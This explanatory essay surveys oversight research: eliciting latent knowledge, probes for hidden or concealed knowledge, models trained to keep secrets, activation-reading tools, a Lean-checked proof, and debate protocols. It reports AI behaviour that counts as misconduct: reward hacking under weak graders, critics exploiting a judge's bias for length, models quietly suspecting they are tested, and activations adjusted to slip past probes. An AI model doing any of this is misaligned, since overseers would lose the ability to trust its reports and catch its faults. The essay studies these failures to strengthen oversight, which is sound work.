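Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove more generally that training which chooses an AI only by its performance cannot guarantee honest answers, even if the labels contain no mistakes. They define an honest answer as the one the AI considers most probable, so an honest AI can be wrong. Suppose an engineer correctly labels 10,000 programs as working or faulty. An AI that predicts whether a program works and one that predicts what the engineer would say both get all 10,000 right, so training may produce either one. The two AIs give different answers about a program whose fault the engineer would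 miss. If the labels contain mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs as well as possible predicts what the engineer would say.

The theorem doesn't establish how often training on correct labels would go wrong. It also covers only methods that don't favor one equally capable AI over another, whereas the penalties in the table are meant to do so. The proof assumes that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. The real problem is harder in this respect because their variables may differ (ontology mismatch).

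*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes another approach, in which developers train a model on judgements of varying quality and tell it how good each evaluator is. They can later ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. For this to work, the model would have to extend the pattern from better evaluators to perfect ones. It might instead learn to give the answer that the best evaluator it had seen would approve, and that evaluator would still miss the faked video.

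### Might honest answers come naturally?

Training might favour the direct translator without any special penalty. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the direct translator only has to read this off, while a human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning. Christiano and colleagues consider this plausible. The argument is less reassuring for language models, which already have a detailed model of what people believe because they learned from text that people wrote.

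A related objection is that developers need a method that works on the systems they build, not on every conceivable system. Optimists expect either that honesty on easy questions will carry over to hard ones, or that people can safely use weaker AI systems to find a better method before building stronger ones. Christiano and colleagues reply that a method that works on human-level AI could stop working soon afterwards with little warning, and that the failure would be hard to notice because a human simulator gives exactly the answers people expect. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a method exists for the worst case. In 2026, Friedl and colleagues offered no solution.

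### Knowledge that models fail to express

Experiments can at least show whether models hold information that their answers leave out. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured this with about 1,700 questions about who married someone or who manufactured, recorded or wrote something. For each question, they had a model generate 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and scored the answers in several ways. They defined the model's knowledge as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right answer scored higher.

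Three of the scores were external, meaning they used only the probabilities the model assigns to text. Two measured how likely the model was to write an answer, and the third measured how likely it was to reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing its output). By the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than every external score by a statistically significant margin.

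For example, one question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's probability of writing each answer was higher for the right answer in three pairs, and its probability of calling each answer true was higher for the right answer in five. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly.

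The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question, by 40% on average. This is a relative gain, so a rise from 50% of pairs to 70% would count as 40%. The average gain was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama, so hidden knowledge seems to depend a good deal on how developers build and train a model. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

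Much of this knowledge was hard to use. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy would have been 32.0%. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and other ways of asking might have drawn out more of what they knew.

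*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a starker case, in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. In a yes-or-no test of validity, the model answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions and so got half right. A probe of its activations got 89.8% right. On the scale used earlier for X-rays, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.96. But a comparison method that used only the wording of the questions scored 0.76, so some of the information could be found without looking inside the model.

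In both experiments, the models failed to express something rather than concealing it, much as a person can recognise a name without being able to recall it.

### Why known facts are an easier case

Gekhman and colleagues already had the answers. They trained the probe on questions with known answers, mostly ones the model could already answer correctly, and used other known answers to grade it. People who want to learn something they don't know have no answers to grade with. (Chess is a partial exception, since researchers can test whether concepts extracted from the program AlphaZero help people find better moves.)

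A probe trained on known facts has the same ambiguity as the reporter in the vault. Suppose researchers train it on thousands of established medical facts, then use it on a model that has inferred from patients' records that a popular drug is harmful. "This is true" and "doctors believe this" match on every training example but differ for the drug. The probe could have learned to detect either, and its perfect record on known facts wouldn't show which.

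Some researchers have tried to do without labelled answers by relying on logic. For example, they look for a pattern in the activations that marks a statement as true whenever it marks its opposite as false. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) notes that later work questioned whether such methods find knowledge or just the most prominent feature. A method could pick out "most people would agree with this" instead of "this is true", because the two follow nearly the same logical pattern.

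*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* looks for the answer a model recognises but doesn't give. To test whether the model uses the pattern they found in its activations, the researchers altered the activations along that pattern, and the model's answers changed. A matched change to a pattern tied to the output had no such effect. This is better evidence than a correlation, because a probe can pick up information that plays no part in a model's answers.

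### Models trained to keep a secret

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) studied deliberate concealment by training models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One kind gave hints about a secret word but never said it. Another followed an instruction written in a simple code but wouldn't reveal the instruction. The third answered questions as if the user were a woman, or in another version a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret from one exchange and any clues the researchers' tools provided.

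The most effective tools used only the model's text, not its internal workings. The researchers wrote the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue, or had the model write the user's next message. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time with the coded instruction and the user's gender. They did much worse with the secret word, apparently because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for the word in another language improved the results.

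Tools that read the model's activations also helped, though less. Some listed words the activations seemed to represent partway through the model's computation. The tools gave the auditor little or no help with the original model, which had not learned the secret, so the clues did come from the secret. The tools worked better in ordinary conversation than when someone asked for the secret directly. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it.

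In an earlier draft, reading activations had looked much more effective for finding the secret word. The researchers had trained those models only on examples related to the secret, which left unnaturally strong traces. The advantage shrank when they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. Real secrets might be even harder to find, since a model could acquire them gradually over long and varied training. But the auditor saw only one exchange, and a person who could keep asking questions might have uncovered these secrets without special tools.

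### Putting activations into words

A probe tests for one thing, which someone has to choose in advance. Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language, so they might reveal things that nobody thought to look for. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to take in another model's activations and answer any question about them. These oracles could recover facts that developers had added to a model by further training, even when the facts did not appear in the text the model was reading. They could do this without having trained on activations from a model altered in this way.

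Oracles can also make things up. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a remedy: asking the same question several times and keeping only answers that come up often enough. This removes random errors but not errors the oracle makes every time. Specialised training can backfire. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), oracles trained on activations from models with secret words developed blind spots for particular concepts.

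The method in Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* needs no labelled answers. One model describes a set of activations in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both when the reconstruction is close to the original. Vague descriptions make reconstruction difficult, so the descriptions should become more informative during training, and Anthropic found that they did. But the reward doesn't measure whether a person would understand a description correctly, so the two models could in principle come to use some words differently from how people use them.

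Anthropic used the method to examine its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. According to Noqta (2026), the method found signs that the model suspected it was being tested but did not say so in about 16% of tasks involving destructive code and 26% of prompts from a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. The difference suggests that the method detects something real, although nobody knows the true rates. In a separate exercise, AI auditors searching a model for hidden motives found them 12–15% of the time with the method and less than 3% of the time without it, so they usually failed even with its help.

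### False alarms and evasion

A tool that monitors every answer has to avoid false alarms as well as find concealed facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests such tools on Chinese models that withhold or misstate politically sensitive facts. These models are more realistic test cases than models that researchers have trained to keep a secret. In one test, the researchers trained probes on 306 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair had the same reply, but one followed an instruction to be honest and the other an instruction to deceive. The researchers then set the threshold so that a probe raised a false alarm on 1% of 10,000 ordinary examples.

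A 1% false-alarm rate, though low for an experiment, is high for everyday use. Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers, 100 of which conceal something, and a probe catches 90 of these. It also raises 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 12 is genuine. A second check with the same error rates would cut the false alarms to about 10 and still catch 81 of the 100, but only if its errors were independent of the first one's. Two probes that read the same activations would probably share many of their mistakes. The false-alarm rate may also be higher on sensitive subjects than on the ordinary examples used to set the threshold.

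Probes can also fail when someone tries to evade them. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* cites work in which researchers adjusted a model's activations to get past probes. The probes then detected none of the harmful behaviour, even though the model continued it as before.

This makes it risky to use a probe for Christiano's version of informed oversight, where the overseer bases rewards on what the AI knows. If developers reward a model when a probe finds nothing wrong, training may change the activations instead of the behaviour. They could keep one probe out of training and use it only for a final check. But if they discard every model that fails the check and train another, they will eventually get one that passes, and it may pass only because the probe can't detect the problem.

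## Can a person with less knowledge and computing power check an AI's work?

People who can't find out what an AI knows can still try to check what it produces. Checking an answer is often much less work than finding it, as with the factors of a large number. Someone who has forgotten the six-digit code of a safe may need a million attempts to open it, but only a few seconds to test a code that somebody suggests. They don't have to trust that person or know how he or she found the code.

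A single test can confirm that something exists, such as a code that opens a safe or an input that crashes a program, but it can't confirm that no input crashes the program. Much of what people want to know about an AI's work is whether something is absent. A client wants to know that a contract contains no damaging clause, and a hospital wants to know that a drug has no dangerous side effects. A mathematical proof that no input crashes the program, however, covers every input at once, and a reader can check it step by step.

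### A proof of 17 million lines

In November 2026, people confirmed an AI-written proof that none of them could have read. The proof was of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis states that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on one line, apart from some that mathematicians already understood. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the proof, produced with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and had no accompanying paper. At ten words a line, reading the code once would take about 30 years at an hour a day.

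Computers needed much less time. Volunteers compiled the code, which takes about 100 gigabytes of memory, and exported the proof as a 61.6-gigabyte file. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a Chinese news report, one program checked the file in under 28 minutes and another in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. A shorter version of 76,000 lines, which would take a person about 50 hours to read, followed on 25 November. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions by computer.

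Eight days before the proof appeared, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. Is the formal statement correct? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement, and not one altered by a changed definition? Is the checking program sound? The day after the release, the communities working on Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, answered yes to all four in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

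Computers can do nearly all the work of checking that the code compiles, that no definitions have been altered and that the checker is sound. Volunteers put the hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. They also ran several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages. This was sensible because Lean's official checker once had an error that could have let a false proof through, though its developers fixed it within four hours of its discovery.

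People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets an account go below zero. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 comes out as 0. If the bank's formal statement uses these numbers for balances, a checker will accept a proof that no balance goes below zero, even when the software lets customers withdraw money they don't have.

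The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its formal statement is only a few lines long and people wrote it before anyone had a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that included the statement, which experts in Lean and number theory have carefully vetted. Someone who wants to rely on the proof therefore has to understand a few lines instead of 17 million, though they won't learn from the certificate why the hypothesis is true.

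### Work that no program can check

Most work has no such checker. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, though nobody can write down the exact criteria. Fuzzy tasks are difficult when people's judgement is wrong in a consistent direction. For example, most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible "aether", and it took decades of experiments and a new theory to change their minds.

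Many tasks have some parts that a computer can check and others that require judgement. A computer can confirm that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what users need. In a clinical trial, it can check the arithmetic but not whether the trial measured the right outcome. People could in principle check an AI's judgements on such questions by working through all the evidence themselves, but an AI is useful largely because they don't have time to do that. Researchers have therefore looked for ways for a person to check a small part of the work and draw a reliable conclusion about the rest.

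### Debate between two AIs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the best-developed proposal, in which two AIs, Alice and Bob, argue before a judge and each is trained to win. If Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday, Bob may suggest Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice can point out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob can reply that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know about passports beforehand, because whichever AI gains from a fact has a reason to bring it up.

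A debate can be short even when the full argument is enormous, because it follows only the point in dispute. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to divide the total, say into 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. The two parts add up to 26, so at least one of them is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, points to the upper half, which contains only 10 primes, and Alice has to divide her 11 in the same way. After at most seven rounds, she is defending a claim about a single number, such as that 91 is prime. The judge works out that 7 × 13 = 91, and Bob wins. For the primes below a trillion, the same procedure takes about 40 rounds, and the judge still only adds pairs of numbers and tests one number at the end.

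Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, to describe what debate adds. Let H be a judge that can carry out any reasonably quick calculation, meaning one whose length grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. A judge working alone can answer only questions that are quick to solve. A judge who receives an answer x can also handle questions whose answers are quick to check, like the code of the safe. If an opponent may then raise an objection y, the judge can settle questions of the form

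∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that there is an answer x to question q that the judge accepts whatever objection y the opponent raises. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulations with astronomically many steps.

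The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake on the small question at the end. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy, not a prediction about real systems. Their proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as something to test for each kind of question.

### Reading 43 bits of a trillion-step calculation

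Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Debate is efficient with your time* how little of a debate the judge has to read. Their method, cross-examination, applies to any calculation a circuit can perform. A circuit is made of gates that each take in two bits (0 or 1) and output one.

Suppose the input is 1, 0, 1, 1. Gate 1 outputs 1 only if the first two bits are both 1, and gate 2 does the same for the last two. Gate 3 outputs 1 if either of the other gates does. The correct values are therefore 0, 1 and 1. To convince the judge that the final result is 0, Alice has to write 0 for gate 3. If she writes the correct value of 1 for gate 2, her value for gate 3 contradicts it. If she writes 0 for gate 2 as well, that contradicts gate 2's inputs, which are both 1. Whenever Alice claims a final result of 0, at least one gate's value contradicts its inputs, and Bob can point to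 that gate.

The judge reads the number of the gate that Bob names, Alice's value for that gate, and the gate's two inputs. Numbering s gates takes log₂ s bits, so the judge reads at most

log₂ s + 3

bits. For a trillion gates this comes to about 43 bits, roughly what a person conveys in a second of speech. Doubling the length of the calculation adds just one bit.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that a debate can settle essentially any problem in PSPACE while the judge reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. For a question of a million bits, they estimate around 20 readings. That estimate is optimistic, because 20 yes-or-no readings can lead to only about a million different places, so 20 is close to the minimum when the answer depends on every bit. A circuit of 10¹⁸ gates could require 63 readings, which would still be very few for a human judge.

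The result assumes that both sides and the judge know the circuit, that the judge can look up any bit without error, and that Alice writes out the values of all trillion gates. The paper leaves open whether debates between real language models come close to this efficiency. Unlike with a circuit, a judge who reads one sentence of advice about a merger may need the rest to understand it.

### When neither side can find the mistake

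If Alice writes out every step, Bob can find an error with about as much work as she did. In the debate about primes, Alice gives only totals, so Bob has to know which total is wrong. In theory he can work this out with unlimited computing power, but real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest debater can exploit that.

Suppose x is the product of two 150-digit primes. A quick calculation called the Miller–Rabin test shows both AIs that x isn't prime, without revealing the factors. Alice nevertheless argues that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but neither he nor Alice can tell which without factoring x, which would take far too long. If Bob picks a range at random each round and Alice divides it into ten again, the chance that his range still contains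 a factor after three rounds is about one in a thousand.

Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. In this example Bob could show the judge the quick test, if the rules allowed it, but many false arguments have no such test. The judge can't solve the problem by ruling against Alice whenever Bob says there must be a flaw somewhere, because Bob could say the same about a correct argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments, so a debater may use them without intending to.

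In their protocol, Bob gives a probability that each of Alice's claims is true, instead of having to find the flaw himself. Alice then has to say which probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. If one of ten claims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true claim, so his estimate for it is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw among ten further claims, the error in the next round is about 0.01. Alice's reward depends on how large an error she can identify, so she gets almost no reward for an argument whose flaw she can't locate herself.

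However, an honest Alice now needs an argument that survives Bob's doubts, so the protocol requires arguments to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose a claim holds if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. Discrediting a quarter of the supporting studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would overturn it. With an ε of 1/4, the conclusion could therefore be certain to be wrong, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, discrediting one of them overturns it, and ρ is 50. A chain of ten steps that all have to be right has a ρ of 10.

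This protection against obfuscation also lets Bob defeat a correct argument if it is delicate, so the judge will reject some true conclusions. The upper limit on how much computation Bob needs contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts in each of Alice's steps. With two parts the factor is 64, but with ten it is more than a billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's. That is true of how his effort grows with longer questions, but only if q stays small. The reward that the theorem guarantees to an honest Alice is 1/ρ^(d+1) for a debate of depth d, so it shrinks quickly as debates get deeper. With ρ = 4 and d = 5 it is 1/4,096 of a point, which might be hard to distinguish from random variation in training.

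The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and corrected the error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Bob either wins by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive, or picks one of its parts to debate further. He can pick at random. If Alice falsely claims that two-thirds of studies support her, at least a quarter of the studies she counts as supporting her do not, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one of these. Eleven independent debates would have a more than 95% chance of catching her. If each study's correctness depends on a similar argument, and so on through three levels, the chance per debate falls to 1 in 64, and 95% certainty takes about 190 debates. With 99 parts at each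 level, checking everything would require checking 970,299 claims.

Bob's strategy no longer depends on guessing what Alice will do, and the guarantee holds for each question instead of on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only information about human judgement is people's answers to questions.

Both protocols encourage Alice to use arguments with some redundancy. To argue that a number x is prime, she could drop the ten ranges and rely on the Miller–Rabin test, which uses a freely chosen number called a base. A prime passes for every base, while a composite number passes for at most a quarter of them. If Alice falsely claims that x passes for most bases, Bob has at least a 75% chance of exposing the claim by testing one base at random, without knowing any factor of x. It is unknown whether most questions about medicine, law or AI safety have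 an argument of this kind.

### Evidence that the judge can't see

In the first experiment with debate, Irving and colleagues had two programs argue about which digit an image showed. The judge, a simple classifier, saw only the pixels the programs revealed. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. In later experiments, judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read, and debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer unopposed.

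Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the story too. Some of the earlier gains therefore came from debaters finding and quoting evidence the judge couldn't see, not from better reasoning about it. Supplying evidence this way is useful if the judge can trust the quotations, but those gains don't show that debate helps a judge who has all the evidence and can't work out what follows from it.

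A similar doubt applies to experiments in which people used simple methods to supervise AI models. A 2026 reanalysis of those experiments, part of a study of confirmation bias, found that the people probably succeeded partly because they knew things the models didn't. An evaluator who already knows the answer will catch a model's mistake with almost any method. As models learn more, fewer evaluators will have this advantage, so the early successes may not carry over.

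### Do people judge better after a debate?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied debate using 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the safety concerns about "mirror life". Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements in three turns of at most 100 words. Neither side had secret evidence. The judges were members of the public without expertise in these subjects, and about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. In all, 507 people took part in five experiments, only one of which was the basic test of debate.

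In that test, the share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. In the consultancy experiment, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The judges started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended not far above it. Of the 92 judges, 38 were right at the start and 53 at the end. The 95% confidence interval around the final 57.6% runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes 50%. The debate and consultancy groups differed by ten points before reading anything and by nine points at the end, a gap that chance could explain in groups this small. The experiment is reasonable evidence that debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but not that people could rely on the result.

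When Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Individual judgements were right 74% of the time when the person's stated confidence was at least 75 out of 100. A developer could act on confident judgements and send the rest to an expert, although only 28% of the judgements met a slightly stricter threshold.

AI judges gained less. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that might be due to chance. Gemma, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so they had little to learn from a debate and could still be misled by it.

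Panels of AI judges did not solve the problem when all the members were copies of one model. In panels of three copies that discussed the question, an outnumbered member switched to the majority's answer 26% of the time when its own answer was right, but only 18% of the time when its own answer was wrong. In panels of different models, outnumbered members switched more often when they were wrong. The study is also limited because no outside experts checked the statements and the questions tested factual knowledge more than long reasoning.

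### A critic has to be better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested AI judges on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The judge could see everything in each task, and a computer could establish the right answer. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution, and another copy of it, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. Scores run from 0 to 100 and give equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

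| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Correct verdicts that the judge had verified, without → with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | programming | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | programming | +1.4 (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
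| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims, for example by working through an input that was supposed to break the program. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said. Elasky and colleagues can't tell whether the critic's advantage or the judge's testing matters more, because both were missing in the same two pairings. Five pairings are also too few to establish a rule, and the three that improved were the most capable.

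Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct ones about as often as before. A single critique provided nearly all of the improvement, and further rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second supporter didn't help. A user who wants to check an AI's code could therefore ask another model for one independent critique and test the specific fault it names.

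The size of the gap between judge and debater also matters for supervising future systems. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this gap with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games out of eleven. They had many pairs of models act as judge and debater, and fitted curves relating success to general ability. They also estimated how well debate would work in a chain, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one.

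For a total gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate was 51.7%, even with the best number of steps. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each worked 72% of the time would give about the same result. For comparison, a judge guessing between two answers in a single debate would be right half the time. The success rate falls further as the supervised system gets stronger. But in the main set of debates, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were hardly any better at misleading them, so improving the judge may be worthwhile. The estimate comes from simple debates between older models, and Engels and colleagues assume that the debaters really oppose each other.

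### Errors that survive review

A check that catches most errors may still give false confidence if developers use it to train the system it checks. Bowkis and colleagues argue this about plans to have AI systems do alignment research, which aims to make later, more powerful systems behave as intended. Training rewards research that reviewers approve, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

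Suppose a batch of reports contains 90 errors that reviewers catch 95% of the time and 10 that they catch 5% of the time. Reviewers will find about 86 of the 100. If training then eliminates the 90 errors they usually catch, the next batch will contain about ten, and reviewers will probably find one or none. The reports will seem almost perfect even though all the errors that are hardest to catch remain. These reviewers may have the whole report in front of them, unlike evaluators who see only a log, and still not recognise what is wrong with it.

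People can also draw an unsound conclusion from reports that are each sound. If ten independent studies suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 20%. Reports from copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing debate methods don't handle this well, because they divide a conclusion into parts but lack a good way to recombine parts that are uncertain and related. Prover-estimator debate lets Bob give a probability to every combination of answers, but ten studies with yes-or-no answers already have 1,024 combinations.

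Human research has the same weaknesses. In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues fear that a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error. They describe a way review could fail but don't estimate how often it would. They acknowledge that many of current models' errors are still relatively easy to catch.

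### Debate during training

A critic that improves along with the AI might keep finding errors that a fixed reviewer would miss. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a grader's mistakes instead of doing the task well. The researchers trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the only grader. They knew the right answers but used them only for measurement.

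In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and decided whether it was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution before the judge decided. The solver received r, the share of the judge's votes in favour of the solution, and the critic received 1 − r.

Under ordinary training, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Debate raised peak accuracy only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and ordinary training. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. Their view is reasonable, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts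 to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

With an even weaker judge, reward hacking began sooner, but adding a round in which the solver answered the critic offset this. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but they measured single verdicts rather than the effects of training on many verdicts.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, even when the solution was right, because the judge favoured longer critiques. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they may leave a critic unable to explain a real but complicated flaw. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction of this kind, debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge. They could also notice the problem and adjust the limit because the mathematics problems had known answers.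 Developers wouldn't have such answers for the work that most needs a judge.

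## How much of what an AI knows can people learn from it?

People can learn whether to accept an AI's answer by checking it, but they may still be unable to answer the next question without the AI. Some obstacles to learning more would remain even if the AI were completely honest and tried to pass on everything useful.

### Agreement between honest parties

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two honest, rational people must have equal estimates if they share a prior (the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence) and their current estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two have seen quite different evidence.

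For example, suppose one of a machine's nine components has failed. Each is equally likely to be the faulty one, and the machine has to be shut down if the fault is in component 3 or 4. An AI's sensor shows whether the fault is in components 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. An engineer's test shows whether it is in 1–4, 5–8 or 9. The AI and the engineer each know what results the other's instrument can give, but not which result it gave this time. The fault is in component 1.

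The AI has narrowed the fault to components 1–3, so it puts the chance of a shutdown at 1/3. The engineer has narrowed it to 1–4 and says 1/2. The AI says 1/3 again, and this time the engineer learns something new. If the sensor had pointed to 4–6, the AI would have used the engineer's answer to narrow the fault to component 4, and would have been certain of a shutdown. The engineer can therefore rule out component 4, and also arrives at 1/3.

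The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked how long such conversations take. Two parties who repeatedly announce their estimates will be within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after about 1/(δε²) messages. The reason is that each announcement takes the previous one into account. If A is one announcement and B the next, B equals A on average, and so

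E[B²] = E[A²] + E[(B − A)²].

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their average square cannot exceed 1. Each time successive announcements differ by more than ε with probability above δ, the average square rises by more than δε², so this can happen fewer than 1/(δε²) times.

With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is 1,000 messages. Aaronson shows that two-bit messages are enough, apart from a constant factor, so the conversation might take a minute of speech. The formula doesn't include how much either party knows, so it gives the same number of messages however much the AI has read.

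### Why agreement is not enough

In Aaronson's example, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that it is 90%. If they reason perfectly from a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. In real conversations, people rarely change their estimates that much after hearing someone else's.

Much depends on whether the two sides share a common prior. Two people might read the same report on a supplier, one that is nine times as likely to appear if the supplier is dishonest. A reader who began with a 50% probability of dishonesty is now at 90%, and one who began at 1% is at about 8%. They still disagree, though they have the same evidence and nothing left to tell each other. Aaronson considers the reply that people's priors differ only because of earlier experiences, and would be the same if traced back far enough. That reply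 is harder to apply to a person and a language model, which never had a common starting point.

The short conversation also requires a lot of computation between messages. The running time of Aaronson's method for parties with limited computing power doesn't depend on how much they know, but it is exponential in 1/ε⁶, which is a million when ε is 0.1. Aaronson says the method isn't practical.

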